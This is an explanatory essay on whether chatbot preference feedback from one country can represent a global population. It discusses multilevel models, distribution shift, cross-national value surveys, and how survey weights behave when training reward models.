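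### Why multilevel models do not escape

MRP can produce an estimate even for a group with no data at all, so it may look like a way out. Applied to countries, its model has the form

answer = μ + α(country) + effects of traits

Here μ is the average across countries, and α is a particular country's difference from that average. The model assumes that these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, whose standard deviation, σ, measures how much countries typically vary.

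Data from one country determine only the sum of μ and that country's α. In the invented example, 58% of people in the home country prefer A. That result fits an overall average of 58% with a country effect of zero just as well as an overall average of 38% with a country effect of +20 points. The data also contain no information about σ, because estimating how much countries differ requires data from more than one.

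The analyst therefore has to supply σ through a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) examines a prior meant to be neutral, which treats all values of σ as equally likely. With only one or two groups, this prior does not yield a valid probability distribution, and the estimate of σ is in effect infinite. It needs at least three groups, and even with four or five it tends to make the estimate too large. In data on coaching in eight schools, Gelman found that the estimate still depended noticeably on which supposedly neutral prior he used.

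His later advice, in *Fitting multilevel models when the number of groups is small* (2019), is to think hard about how large the effects could be. That is sensible, but with data from only one country, the result will largely reflect the analyst's assumption. Suppose the analyst has no prior view of μ and wants to predict the answer in a missing country with the same mix of traits as the home country. The prediction equals the home country's figure, with a standard deviation of √2 × σ, because both countries may differ from the overall average. With the same feedback, the 95% interval is about ±14 points if the analyst sets σ at 5 points and about ±55 if the analyst sets it at 20.

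MRP does much better when only a few regions are missing. Kastellec, Lax and Phillips (2019), in *Estimating State Public Opinion With Multi-Level Regression and Poststratification using R*, estimate support for same-sex marriage in every US state from five national polls taken in 2004. The polls had 6,341 respondents but none from Alaska or Hawaii, so the researchers set those states' effects to zero.

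They had good reason to think this would do little harm. The polls covered the other 48 states and Washington, D.C., which the researchers treated as a state. After the model accounted for people's traits and for each state's region, religious make-up and vote in the 2004 presidential election, the remaining differences between states had a standard deviation of only 0.04 on the model's scale, or at most about one percentage point. Unless Alaska is unusual, setting its effect to zero should produce an error of about one percentage point.

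The 49 places also let the model estimate how opinion varies with a state's characteristics. Support was lower where more people were evangelical Protestants or Mormons, and higher where John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, had won more of the vote. Kastellec and colleagues could apply those patterns to Alaska because they knew its religious make-up and its vote. A developer with one country's data knows how religious Kenya is, but can't estimate how a country's religiosity relates to its people's preferences, because that requires data from more than one country.

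### Who is asked, and how they would answer

Machine-learning researchers describe the same problem as two kinds of shift between a model's training data and the place where people use it. In a covariate shift, the mix of people changes, but people with the same traits still answer alike. In a conditional shift, people with the same traits answer differently. World 1 has only a covariate shift, which weighting corrects. World 2 also has a conditional shift of 20 points. Weighting does not correct this shift, and the method of Dever and colleagues assumes there is none.

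*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined how often covariate shift fully explains why results differ between sites. It used two projects in which laboratories in the United States and abroad repeated the same psychology experiments, providing 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, the researchers treated only one site's result as known. They adjusted that result for differences in traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, and calculated a range that should contain the other site's result 95% of the time.

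The ranges contained the real result less often than that. Sometimes they did worse than ranges that ignored the differences between sites, because the adjustment made the researchers too confident about the remaining differences. Most of the studies measured how an experimental treatment changed people's answers, so the findings may not carry over exactly to average opinions. Still, a conditional shift appeared even though these laboratories were trying to run identical experiments.

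Weighting can also fall short between American states. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) used census records from 103,021 people in New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, the method gave a set of possible answers that was meant to include the right one 80% of the time. Weighting the New Yorkers to resemble South Dakotans brought the actual rate closer to 80%, but it still fell short. In *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026), newer methods that combine weighting with predictions did substantially better than weighting alone at carrying income estimates between states, but their margins of error could still be too narrow for California, New York and Tennessee.

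Preference data can lack overlap in prompts as well as in people. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of one group of raters judging whether a model is helpful and another judging whether it is harmless. The first group asks for assistance, and the second tries to provoke harmful replies. If the two sets of prompts share none of the underlying features that matter to raters, a developer cannot work out how the first group would judge answers to the second group's prompts. Users in different countries also ask about different things. An American log may contain almost no questions about dowries, so a developer would lack even American opinions on how a chatbot should answer them.

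### What one-country data can still show

One country's feedback does place some limits on the global average. On a yes-or-no question, the share of missing people who say yes must lie between 0% and 100%. If W is the missing share of the target population and C is the covered country's average, the global average must lie between

(1 − W) × C and (1 − W) × C + W

In the invented example, W is 0.9 and C is 58%, so between 5.8% and 95.8% of the target population prefers A. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about other countries, but the gap between them always equals the missing share, however many ratings the developer collects. No country has as much as a quarter of the world's adults, so for a global target the bounds are always more than 75 points apart. Data from a country with less than half of the target population can't establish which answer the majority prefers, because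 everyone else might prefer the other answer.

To get narrower bounds, the developer has to assume a limit on how much countries differ. Suppose people elsewhere differ on average by at most D points from people at home with the same education. The global average then lies within W × D points of the weighted estimate of 53.5%. The last column of the table converts each share into A's lead over B in a reward model trained on choices from the whole target population.

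| Largest assumed difference, D | Prefer A, whole target population | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| 5 points | 49.0% to 58.0% | −0.04 to 0.32 |
| 10 points | 44.5% to 62.5% | −0.22 to 0.51 |
| 20 points | 35.5% to 71.5% | −0.60 to 0.92 |
| No limit | 5.8% to 95.8% | −2.79 to 3.13 |

The developer can also use a form of sensitivity analysis to calculate how large the difference would have to be to reverse the result. Here, the majority would disappear if people elsewhere were only 3.9 points less likely to prefer A (3.5/0.9). If the weighted estimate had been 75%, the difference would have to be about 28 points. One country's feedback is therefore a better guide on questions where its people overwhelmingly agree, provided that other countries don't differ enormously.

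Huang developed a version of this analysis for experiments. It divides the bias into the share of people left out and how much leaving them out changes the effect, then calculates how different those people would have to be to overturn the finding. To judge whether such a difference is plausible, researchers can leave out a group they have data on. For example, a developer could drop every rating from the American South, predict the South's preferences from the rest of the country, and compare the prediction with the real ratings. If such predictions were often wrong by four points, the developer would have little reason to trust a result that a 3.9-point difference could reverse.

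A test like this probably understates the differences between countries, because Jin and colleagues found that sites in the United States tended to differ more from sites abroad than from one another. They also found that the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift when both were measured in standard deviations. This could help to set D, because researchers can calculate the covariate shift from people's traits alone, without any answers from the target population. Ranges based on this pattern contained the other site's result about as often as they should, and were much narrower than worst-case ranges.

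In the invented example, the shares with a degree (40% and 15%) differ by about 0.51 standard deviations. The part of people's choices that education does not explain has a standard deviation of about 48 points. Under the rule, D is therefore about 25 points (0.51 × 48), which puts the global share who prefer A between about 31% and 76%. That range is narrower than the worst case, but it is still too wide to tell whether a majority prefers A.

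The rule may not hold for a model that only one country can use. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that many small, random influences make sites differ, and they limit their conclusions to studies whose organisers tried to keep conditions the same. They warn against applying the rule when recruitment changes, for instance when one study uses students and another only middle-aged people. A law that admits only one nationality changes recruitment more sharply than that. Surveys that asked the same question in many countries offer a more direct way to choose D.

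## How much of the difference between countries can demographics explain?

Weighting one country's users could still work if countries differed mainly in their mix of people. If Nigerians disagreed with Americans only because Nigerians are younger, poorer and more religious on average, a developer could give more weight to young, poor and religious Americans. Surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions show how realistic this assumption is. They also show roughly how much countries typically differ, which a developer can't learn from one country's feedback.

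### How much of the variation lies between countries?

Researchers usually begin by dividing the variance, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, into a part within countries and a part between them. Suppose two countries of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 60% say yes in one and 40% in the other. Half of all people say yes, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Within each country, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The other 0.01 comes from the difference between the countries, so country accounts for 4% of the variance.

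The two countries have opposite majorities even though the country share is small. A small share means that nationality doesn't predict well what any one person thinks, but national averages can still be far apart. A developer trying to represent a population needs those averages.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three sets of surveys to examine what people consider important in life. The largest set covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values showed the pattern expected of a shared national culture.

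Countries differ more on more specific questions. *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”* (Saucier, Kenner and colleagues, 2015) compares college students' online answers to 281 statements and questions across 30 countries. The table shows the share of the variance explained by country, before and after the researchers adjusted for individual differences in how people use answer scales. The last column converts the unadjusted share into the standard deviation of national averages on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly overall (50 percentage points × the square root of the share).

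| Statement or topic | Country's share | After removing scale use | Standard deviation between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people attend religious meetings | 39% | 27% | 31 points |
| We need tough leaders who restore traditional values | 28% | 21% | 26 points |
| All children need to learn respect for authority | 24% | 20% | 24 points |
| The father should be the head of the family | 22% | 16% | 23 points |
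| All 281 items, average | 12% | 10% | 17 points |
| Basic personal values, average of 10 items | 8% | 7% | 14 points |
| Personality, average of 40 items | 7% | 7% | 13 points |

Even the 8% for basic values is large for a developer with data from only one country. If the standard deviation between countries is 14 points, the 95% interval for a country that is missing from the data but has the same mix of traits is about ±39 points.

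Representative samples give a similar ranking of topics. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) analysed 243 questions from the latest World Values Survey, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. Country accounted for 31% of the variance on sexuality, 26% on religion, 17% on migration, 17% on corruption, and 9% on science and technology. It accounted for less than 50% on every question. The figures depend partly on which countries take part. When the researchers added more European countries, the new results correlated at only 0.60 with the old ones.

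The gaps on sexuality are wide in absolute terms too. *Emancipating Sexuality* scores people from 0 to 1 on their acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. The average was 0.03 in Bangladesh, 0.09 in Nigeria and 0.67 in Denmark.

How much of the variance in attitudes to authority country explains depends on the wording of the questions. Country explained a large share when Saucier and colleagues asked about tough leaders and respect for authority. But in the analysis by Palikot and colleagues, it explained on average less than 10% for a group of questions about the qualities people want in children, including obedience. An average over a whole topic can hide one question on which countries disagree.

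The differences between countries also change over time. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tracked answers to 40 questions in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The standard deviation of national averages grew by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality and by 42% for the importance of obedience in children, mostly in the first five of seven survey rounds. A developer who relied on a survey from the 1980s would underestimate how much countries differ on these two questions.

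### Do people with similar traits still differ?

The student survey is also a rough test of whether schooling explains these gaps. Saucier and colleagues recruited students partly to keep education levels similar across countries, and the average age in each of the 30 samples was between 20 and 27. With age and schooling nearly equal, country still accounted for more than a third of the variance in religious attendance and about a quarter in respect for authority. Age and schooling therefore can't explain most of the differences between countries among these students.

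The samples differed in other ways. Women made up 22% of the students in Bangladesh and 88% in Poland. Students everywhere were probably richer than other people in their countries, and they may be a more select group in countries where few people go to university.

*On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021) used the World Values Survey and found that socio-demographic categories, as well as ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, explained almost nothing about values beyond what nations already explained. When people's answers were averaged within towns and regions, nation captured most of the remaining variation. This does not contradict the much smaller shares in the table, because averaging cancels out differences between individuals.

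Their finding limits what weighting can do, because weighting corrects less when traits predict answers only weakly within the covered country. *Endogenous Partitions* reports a similar result. It sorts respondents from 81 countries into groups according to their survey answers, and this reduces disagreement within groups roughly ten times as much as sorting them by traits such as gender. The method was certain to do better because it chooses groups to reduce disagreement, but the margin is large. In the United States, the groups reflect mainly religious and moral values, which a developer is unlikely to know about its users.

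On some questions, the effect of a demographic trait varies widely between countries. In a 34-country survey reported by Metro Weekly (2020), 79% of South Koreans aged 18 to 29 said society should accept homosexuality, compared with 23% of those over 50. The age gap was much smaller elsewhere, and in 12 of the countries younger adults were not more accepting. The effect of gender also varies, and in World Values Survey data from 2017 to 2021, women were more accepting of homosexuality than men almost exclusively in Europe and the Americas. A developer that learned the effect of age or gender from Americans would therefore apply the wrong correction in many other countries.

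National income looks more useful than any of these traits. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar income per person have held similar values for 40 years. But a country's wealth, like its divorce law, affects everyone who lives there, so giving more weight to poor Americans would not reproduce the effect of living in a poorer country. Wealth also leaves much unexplained. Much cultural change comes from economic development and from younger generations replacing older ones, but roughly half of the variation in broad national orientations is specific to each country and has lasted for generations.

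### Splitting a gap into composition and country effect

Labour economists have a standard way to separate these explanations, which they use for differences in pay. Let H be the average answer in the home country, F the average in a foreign country, and H* the home average after weighting to the foreign country's mix of traits. Then

H − F = (H − H*) + (H* − F)

The first bracket is the composition effect, the part of the gap that comes from having a different mix of people. The second is the country effect, the difference that remains between people with the same traits. In world 2 of the earlier example, 58% of people in the home country preferred answer A, compared with 33% elsewhere. Reweighting the home country's responses to match the lower share of graduates elsewhere reduces the 58% to 53%. Composition explains 5 of the 25 points, and the country effect is the other 20.

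For a single yes-or-no trait, the composition effect equals the difference in how common the trait is between the two countries multiplied by the difference it makes within the home country. In the example, that is 25% × 20 points. This limits how much of a gap weighting can close. Evans and colleagues found that 65% of Indians and 23% of Americans consider divorce morally wrong, a gap of 42 points. If the share of graduates were 30 points higher in the United States, weighting by education could close at most 30 points of that gap, and only if every American without a degree considered divorce wrong and no graduate did. If American graduates and non-graduates differed by 10 points, weighting would close 3 points.

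Adjusting for several traits together can close more of the gap between countries. Religion is the most likely to help, because it varies so much between countries and is closely tied to views on sex and the family. A developer could give extra weight to Americans who attend services every week, but few Americans are Hindus, and a devout Baptist in Georgia may not view divorce as a devout Hindu in Gujarat does. The result also depends on whether researchers treat religiosity as a trait like age, which makes differences in it part of composition, or as part of a country's culture, which makes them part of the country effect. Two researchers could therefore report very different results from the same data.

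The result also depends on whether the calculation uses the differences between demographic groups at home or abroad. Suppose that the oldest group's share of the population is 20 percentage points higher in a foreign country than at home, and the youngest group's share is 20 points lower. Suppose also that the two groups differ by 10 points at home and by 56 points abroad, as they do in South Korea. The composition effect is then 2 points using the home difference and about 11 using the foreign one. A developer with feedback only from the home country can calculate only the 2-point effect.

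An application to Chile compared two years, 1998 and 2018, instead of two countries. Acceptance of homosexuality rose over that period, and changes in age, birth cohort, gender, education, location, religiosity, politics and social capital explained roughly 11% of the rise. Someone who had only the 1998 answers and weighted them to match the 2018 population on these traits would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the change. Much of the unexplained change came from shifts in attitude within particular social groups. Weighting cannot capture these shifts because it holds each group's attitudes fixed. Two decades of change in one country are not the same as a difference between two countries, but the study used more traits than most developers could hope to collect.

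The most direct test for chatbot feedback would be to weight Americans' answers so that the sample's traits match another country's population, then compare the weighted answers with those people in that country actually give. No published study appears to have done this for a broad set of moral and social questions. Jin and colleagues ran a similar check on psychology experiments and found that adjusting for people's traits often failed to predict the result at another site.

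World Values Survey data would be enough to run the test. A researcher would take the American respondents and weight them by age, sex, education and income to match, say, Nigeria. For each question, the share of the gap that weighting closes is

(H − H*) / (H − F)

where H is now the American average and F the Nigerian one. A result of 1 means that composition explains everything, and 0 means that it explains nothing. A negative result means that weighting moved the estimate away from the truth. Running the test twice, with and without religiosity, would show how much depends on that one trait. The researcher should also report how few Americans carry most of the weight, since an estimate for Nigeria that rests on 15 respondents could be close by luck.

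### Which countries are furthest away?

A developer may also want to know which missing countries are likely to cause the largest errors. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) built a measure of cultural distance for this kind of comparison. They adapted a statistic that biologists use for genetic differences between populations, treating each survey question like a gene and each answer like a variant of that gene.

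For one question, let A be the chance that two people drawn from the two countries combined give different answers, and let B be the chance that two people from the same country do. The distance between the countries is (A − B) / A. In the example of two countries with 60% and 40% saying yes, A is 50% and B is 48%, so the distance is 0.04. It is 0 if the two countries answer identically and 1 if everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The overall distance is the average across questions.

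The researchers used World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, collected between 2005 and 2014. They merged answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" so that a national habit of choosing extreme answers would not look like a difference in beliefs. Merging answers also hides real differences in how strongly people hold a view. The table gives some of the results.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
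|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

By this measure, American feedback should represent Canadians much better than Egyptians, and Chinese feedback should represent the Vietnamese better than Nigerians. The rankings are fairly stable. When the researchers discarded a random half of the questions, the distances from the United States still correlated at 0.95 with the originals.

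The measure gives a distance but no direction. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, at 0.115 and 0.102, but they are 0.261 from each other, further apart than the United States and Egypt. On divorce, Swedes are more tolerant than Americans and Indians are less so. A developer who knew only each country's distance from the United States would not know which way to adjust the model. The measure also does not control for age, schooling or income, so a large distance could come from demographic composition, country effects or both.

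The paper's most useful result for a developer with data from one country may be its comparison of regions within countries. The average distance between regions was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. American regions are so alike that a developer could predict the South's ratings from those of the other states and still learn almost nothing about ratings in Egypt. Predicting one Indian region's ratings from those of the others would be a harder test.

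### Can immigrants stand in for their countries of origin?

Nigerians in the United States could represent people in Nigeria only if the two groups had similar views, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

People with more schooling often find it easier to move abroad. Their views may also have been closer to Americans' views before they left, since Jackson and Medvedev cite an analysis that found a worldwide link between educational attainment and cultural similarity to the United States. A developer could weight the immigrants to match schooling in Nigeria, but this would not correct for whatever made one graduate emigrate and another stay, such as ambition, family ties or dislike of local customs.

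Living in a new country may change people's views, but the evidence is indirect. When Akaliyski and colleagues plotted the values of various social groups from five large countries, the groups clustered by nation. This suggests that people take on much of the outlook of the society around them, though the plot can't show how quickly newcomers do.

Singapore suggests that shared ancestry may not keep countries culturally close over the long run. Most of its citizens descend from Chinese migrants, but Muthukrishna and colleagues found that Singapore was culturally much closer to the United States (0.038) than to China (0.124). British rule, the English language and rapid economic growth may have contributed, and China has changed a great deal since those migrants left. More generally, ancestry was a weak guide to culture, as genetic distance from the United States had a correlation of only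 about 0.2 with cultural distance.

Countries also change after people leave them. In Pakistan, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child rose from 32% in the country's first World Values Survey to 49% in the latest. In Australia, it fell from 39% to 18%. Someone who left Pakistan before the increase might describe a more permissive country than today's, while an Australian who emigrated decades ago might describe a stricter one.

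Developers could still use ratings from immigrants as a warning that a country differs from the United States. If schooling and years in the United States mostly pull immigrants towards American views, the gap between them and other Americans with the same traits will be smaller than the real gap between the countries. If Nigerian immigrants were 15 points less likely than comparable Americans to prefer an answer, for example, the developer would have reason to expect a country effect of at least 15 points. Finding no gap would be much less informative, because the people who disagreed most with Americans may never have moved. A gap can also mislead when people emigrate because they reject the dominant values at home. Secular people who leave a religious country may be more liberal than the average American, and their ratings would wrongly suggest that the country is more liberal than the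 United States.

### Which judgements might travel better?

Some feedback hardly depends on values. A program that passes its tests in one country passes them in every country, and a rater's nationality matters only if it affects whether they notice a mistake. Most factual answers are also the same everywhere, but some depend on where the user lives, such as whether a 19-year-old can buy alcohol or how to register a company. American raters might mark down an answer that is correct in Kenya.

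The best direct comparison of helpfulness and harm ratings is still by Ali and colleagues, who found no significant difference between raters in the United States and Germany. Even the largest estimated difference, on helpfulness, would mean that when 50% of Americans gave at least a certain rating, about 46% of Germans did. The result is encouraging for a developer that wants to use American ratings in Germany. It provides little evidence about Egypt or Indonesia, which are culturally much further from the United States, or about topics other than gender.

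Value surveys suggest that ratings of politeness may be among the most likely to differ between countries. In Schwartz's theory of values, politeness belongs to conformity, along with obedience and honouring one's parents, and conformity was the only kind of value that Fischer and Schwartz singled out as a good candidate for measuring shared culture. Their survey respondents rated how important such values were to them, not how polite particular sentences sounded, so ratings of chatbot answers could vary more or less than the survey results suggest.

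How much countries disagree about whether an answer is harmful probably depends on the kind of harm. People in most countries would presumably object to an answer that helps someone poison a neighbour. They are likely to disagree more about answers on sex before marriage, since sexuality had the largest country share of any topic in the analysis by Palikot and colleagues. Palikot and colleagues also cite earlier work in which moral judgements about purity differed most between groups. If a safety team trains one model to recognise every kind of harmful answer, ratings from one country could therefore work well for answers about poisons but badly for answers about sex education.

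The form of the feedback matters as well. Suppose that people abroad are stricter than Americans and would score every answer one point lower on a five-point scale. American scores would then be too generous, but American choices between two answers would still be right, because taking a point off both leaves the difference unchanged:

[r(A) − 1] − [r(B) − 1] = r(A) − r(B)

Unlike thumbs-up ratings, comparisons remove this kind of national difference, unless people abroad object to something that only one of the answers contains. If home users give a blunt answer a lead of 0.5 over a deferential one, 62% of them choose it. If bluntness counts against an answer by one point more abroad, the lead becomes −0.5, and only 38% of people there would choose it.

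## What happens when weights are applied in model training?

A developer whose users live mostly in one country may still have a little feedback from abroad, perhaps from a short trial or an earlier product. The developer can give that feedback more weight when training the reward model. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons. The home country has 4% of the target population but supplies 99,000 of the comparisons, and a random sample of people elsewhere supplies the other 1,000. As in the earlier example, 70% of home users prefer answer A, and 60% of people elsewhere prefer answer B.

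### From a survey weight to a training loss

Training a reward model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores predict the recorded choices. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss on one comparison is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the answer the person chose)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the chosen answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Ordinary training adds up the losses on all comparisons and adjusts the model to make the total smaller. Weighted training multiplies each loss by a weight, w, before adding:

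weighted loss = Σ w × loss

With post-stratification weights, home comparisons get 4%/99%, or about 0.04, and foreign ones get 96%/1%, or 96.

Without weights, 69.7% of the choices favour A, and the best-fitting lead for A is 0.83. With weights, a thousand foreign comparisons are enough to reverse the ranking. A's share falls to 41.2%, which matches the target population, and B leads by 0.36.

A developer can also copy comparisons instead of weighting them. Including a comparison twice adds its loss to the total twice, as a weight of 2 would. To get the same balance by copying, the developer would keep one copy of each home comparison and 2,376 copies of each foreign one. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) confirms that copying and weighting lead to the same loss on average. It also warns that copying people with a rare outcome can make a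 model overestimate how common that outcome is. A developer should therefore base weights on who made a comparison, not on which answer won.

The two methods can still behave differently during training, because a model learns from small batches of examples. With weighting, about half of all batches of 64 would contain no foreign comparison. In a batch with exactly one, that comparison would carry 97% of the weight, so one person's choice would largely determine the update. With copying, almost every batch would consist mostly of foreign comparisons, and the updates would be steadier.

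### PAIR: a test on simulated raters

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter proposed in 2024 that machine-learning researchers try survey weights on the people who label training data. In their example, a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more willing than others to label photos of possible parking violations, and more likely to see a violation, so the labels would show too many violations.

They considered two other remedies, recruiting a wider range of labellers and training labellers to judge alike. Many people have no interest in the work, though, and training is expensive and removes differences of opinion that may be worth keeping. Weighting keeps those differences, but as in surveys, it corrects the mix of people only if the developer knows the right traits.

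Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested the idea in a simulation. PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, works by copying instances. The researchers started with 3,000 English-language tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. For each tweet, they randomly selected 12 people's labels and calculated the share who had flagged it.

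The researchers then invented a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator. Type A was less likely than average to flag a tweet, and type B was more likely. For example, if half of the real labellers had found a tweet offensive, a shift of 20 percentage points gave a type A annotator a 30% chance of flagging it and a type B annotator a 70% chance. They ran the simulation with six shifts, from 5 to 30 points, and built four sets of training data for each.

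| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

The adjusted data came from the unbalanced set with nine labels. Type A annotators were half of the population but supplied two-thirds of those labels, so their weight was 0.75. Type B annotators supplied one-third, so their weight was 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, which means adding one copy of every type B label.

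The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model than today's chatbots, to predict the labels on 2,000 tweets. They used another 500 tweets to tune the training and tested the model on the remaining 500. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of real labellers who had flagged it.

For offensive language, copying kept calibration errors in the adjusted set close to those in the representative set at every size of shift, while errors in both unbalanced sets grew with the shift. F1 scores, which combine the share of offensive tweets a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right, were similar for all four sets. F1 depends only on the final yes or no, so lowering a probability from 80% to 65% doesn't change it.

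That difference would matter in a reward model, because reinforcement learning uses how much higher one answer scores than another, as well as which scores higher. If 55% of the target population prefers an answer but the figure in the data is 70%, the reward model correctly scores that answer higher, but by 0.85 instead of 0.20. Training then pushes the main model too strongly towards that answer.

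The results for hate speech were unclear. People had flagged it in only 16.7% of cases, and for shifts of 10 to 20 points the model trained on representative data had the worst average calibration of the four. Copying did no better than leaving the sets unbalanced. Among tweets that 40% to 60% of people had flagged, the adjusted model did about as well as the representative one for both kinds of label. This suggests that the rarity of hate speech caused the unclear results, but the filtered sets were small, with 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

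PAIR's success does not show that weights would repair feedback from one country. The simulated annotators differed only by type, which was the trait the researchers weighted by, whereas real people from two countries differ in many ways at once. Both types had also labelled every tweet, but a few foreign users would have rated only a fraction of the prompts. The weights differed by a factor of 2, compared with 2,376 in the invented dataset. Finally, the researchers used RoBERTa to sort tweets into two categories and did not train a reward model or a chatbot, so the experiment provides no evidence about how a chatbot's answers would change.

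### The price of a weight of 96

Large weights make an estimate depend on few people. In the invented dataset, the effective sample size is

100,000² / (99,000 × 0.0404² + 1,000 × 96²) ≈ 1,085

Almost all of the information about the target population comes from the 1,000 foreign comparisons. The developer could delete all but 42 of the home comparisons, leaving 1,042 in the same proportions as the target population, and still estimate the average almost as accurately.

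Survey researchers often trim extreme weights to limit this effect. The table shows how less extreme weights would change the estimated share who prefer A. The true share is 41.2%.

| Home weight | Foreign weight | Estimated share who prefer A | Bias | Sampling margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69.7% | 28.5 points | ±0.3 points | 100,000 |
| 0.51 | 50 | 55.0% | 13.8 points | ±1.5 points | 3,960 |
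| 0.10 | 90 | 43.0% | 1.8 points | ±2.7 points | 1,234 |
| 0.04 | 96 | 41.2% | 0 points | ±2.9 points | 1,085 |

Full weights are clearly worth the added noise here, because people at home and elsewhere differ by 30 points. With a foreign weight of 50, the wrong answer still ranks first. But if the two groups differed by less than about 1.6 points, the unweighted estimate would usually be closer to the truth, because the noise the weights add would exceed the bias they remove. A developer can't tell in advance which questions have such small differences, and it has to use one set of weights for all questions unless it has evidence on each.

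The figure of 1,085 is also optimistic. It would hold only if every comparison were an independent answer to the same question, but real users write their own prompts, so only a handful of the 1,000 foreign comparisons might concern divorce. If 100 people supplied ten comparisons each, the foreign data would reflect only 100 people's tastes. One careless foreign rater would count as much as 2,376 home users. If all the foreign comparisons came from Canada, Canadians would have 96% of the influence on the global model.

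However, the calculation gives too little weight to the home comparisons for judgements that hardly depend on values, such as whether a program works. A reward model trained on 1,042 comparisons would be much less accurate on these than one trained on 100,000. Ideally, the developer would use all the home data for judgements that people everywhere share and rely on foreign data where countries differ, but a single pair of weights cannot do both.

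### Can a large network ignore the weights?

Weights may also have less effect than the arithmetic implies. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell 5,000 photos of cats from 5,000 photos of dogs. They weighted one kind of photo up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks labelled more photos as the animal with the heavier weight. After many passes through the data, the weights no longer affected the share of new photos that standard networks labelled as dogs.

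The shape of the loss explains why. When a reward model already gives the chosen answer a large lead, m, the loss on that comparison is close to e^(−m). Multiplying by 96 gives

96 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 4.6))

so the weight has the same effect as making the lead 4.6 points smaller. That is a big change when leads are around 1. But a network large enough to fit every choice can keep reducing its loss by making all the leads larger, and once they reach the hundreds, 4.6 points hardly matter.

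Repeating examples instead of weighting them does not avoid the problem. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times. In the simple linear case, long training settles on the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Repeating an example doesn't change its position, so the boundary stays the same.

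Weights keep their effect when the model cannot fit every training example. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved for linear models that weights change only the speed of learning when a boundary can separate the classes, but help determine the final solution when none can. This probably helped PAIR, because each tweet had several labels that often conflicted. No classifier can fit both a yes and a no for the same text, so the best it can do is predict the weighted share of yes labels.

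Chatbot logs usually contain only one person's choice between any two answers, so a large reward model could memorise every choice, even when choices about similar answers conflict. Similarly, when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the photos, the networks could still fit all the training labels, and weights still made little difference.

Wang and colleagues attribute this problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replaced the tail of the loss with one that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/m, where m is the lead. With that tail, only a lead 96 times as large cancels a weight of 96, however long training lasts. On image tests, models trained with their weighted loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than models trained with the usual weighted loss. A reward model trained this way would lose the Bradley–Terry link between the lead and the share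 of people who prefer an answer, so a developer would need another way to calibrate it.

Stopping training early is simpler. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune it for three or four passes through the data, but with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the weights' effect. But the outcome then depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is. A developer who calculates a weight of 96 from population figures may get the effect of a much smaller one, and could find out only by testing the reward model on foreign comparisons held out of training.

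Recent work shows that weighting preference data can make a substantial difference to reward models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, which collects people's choices between chatbot answers. They wanted a reward model that would do well on science, mathematics and coding, as judged by qualified labellers or automatic checks. They learned the weights from data rather than calculating them from population shares. Starting with equal weights, they trained a model, estimated how a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss on 6,796 target comparisons, adjusted the weights to reduce that loss, and repeated the process.

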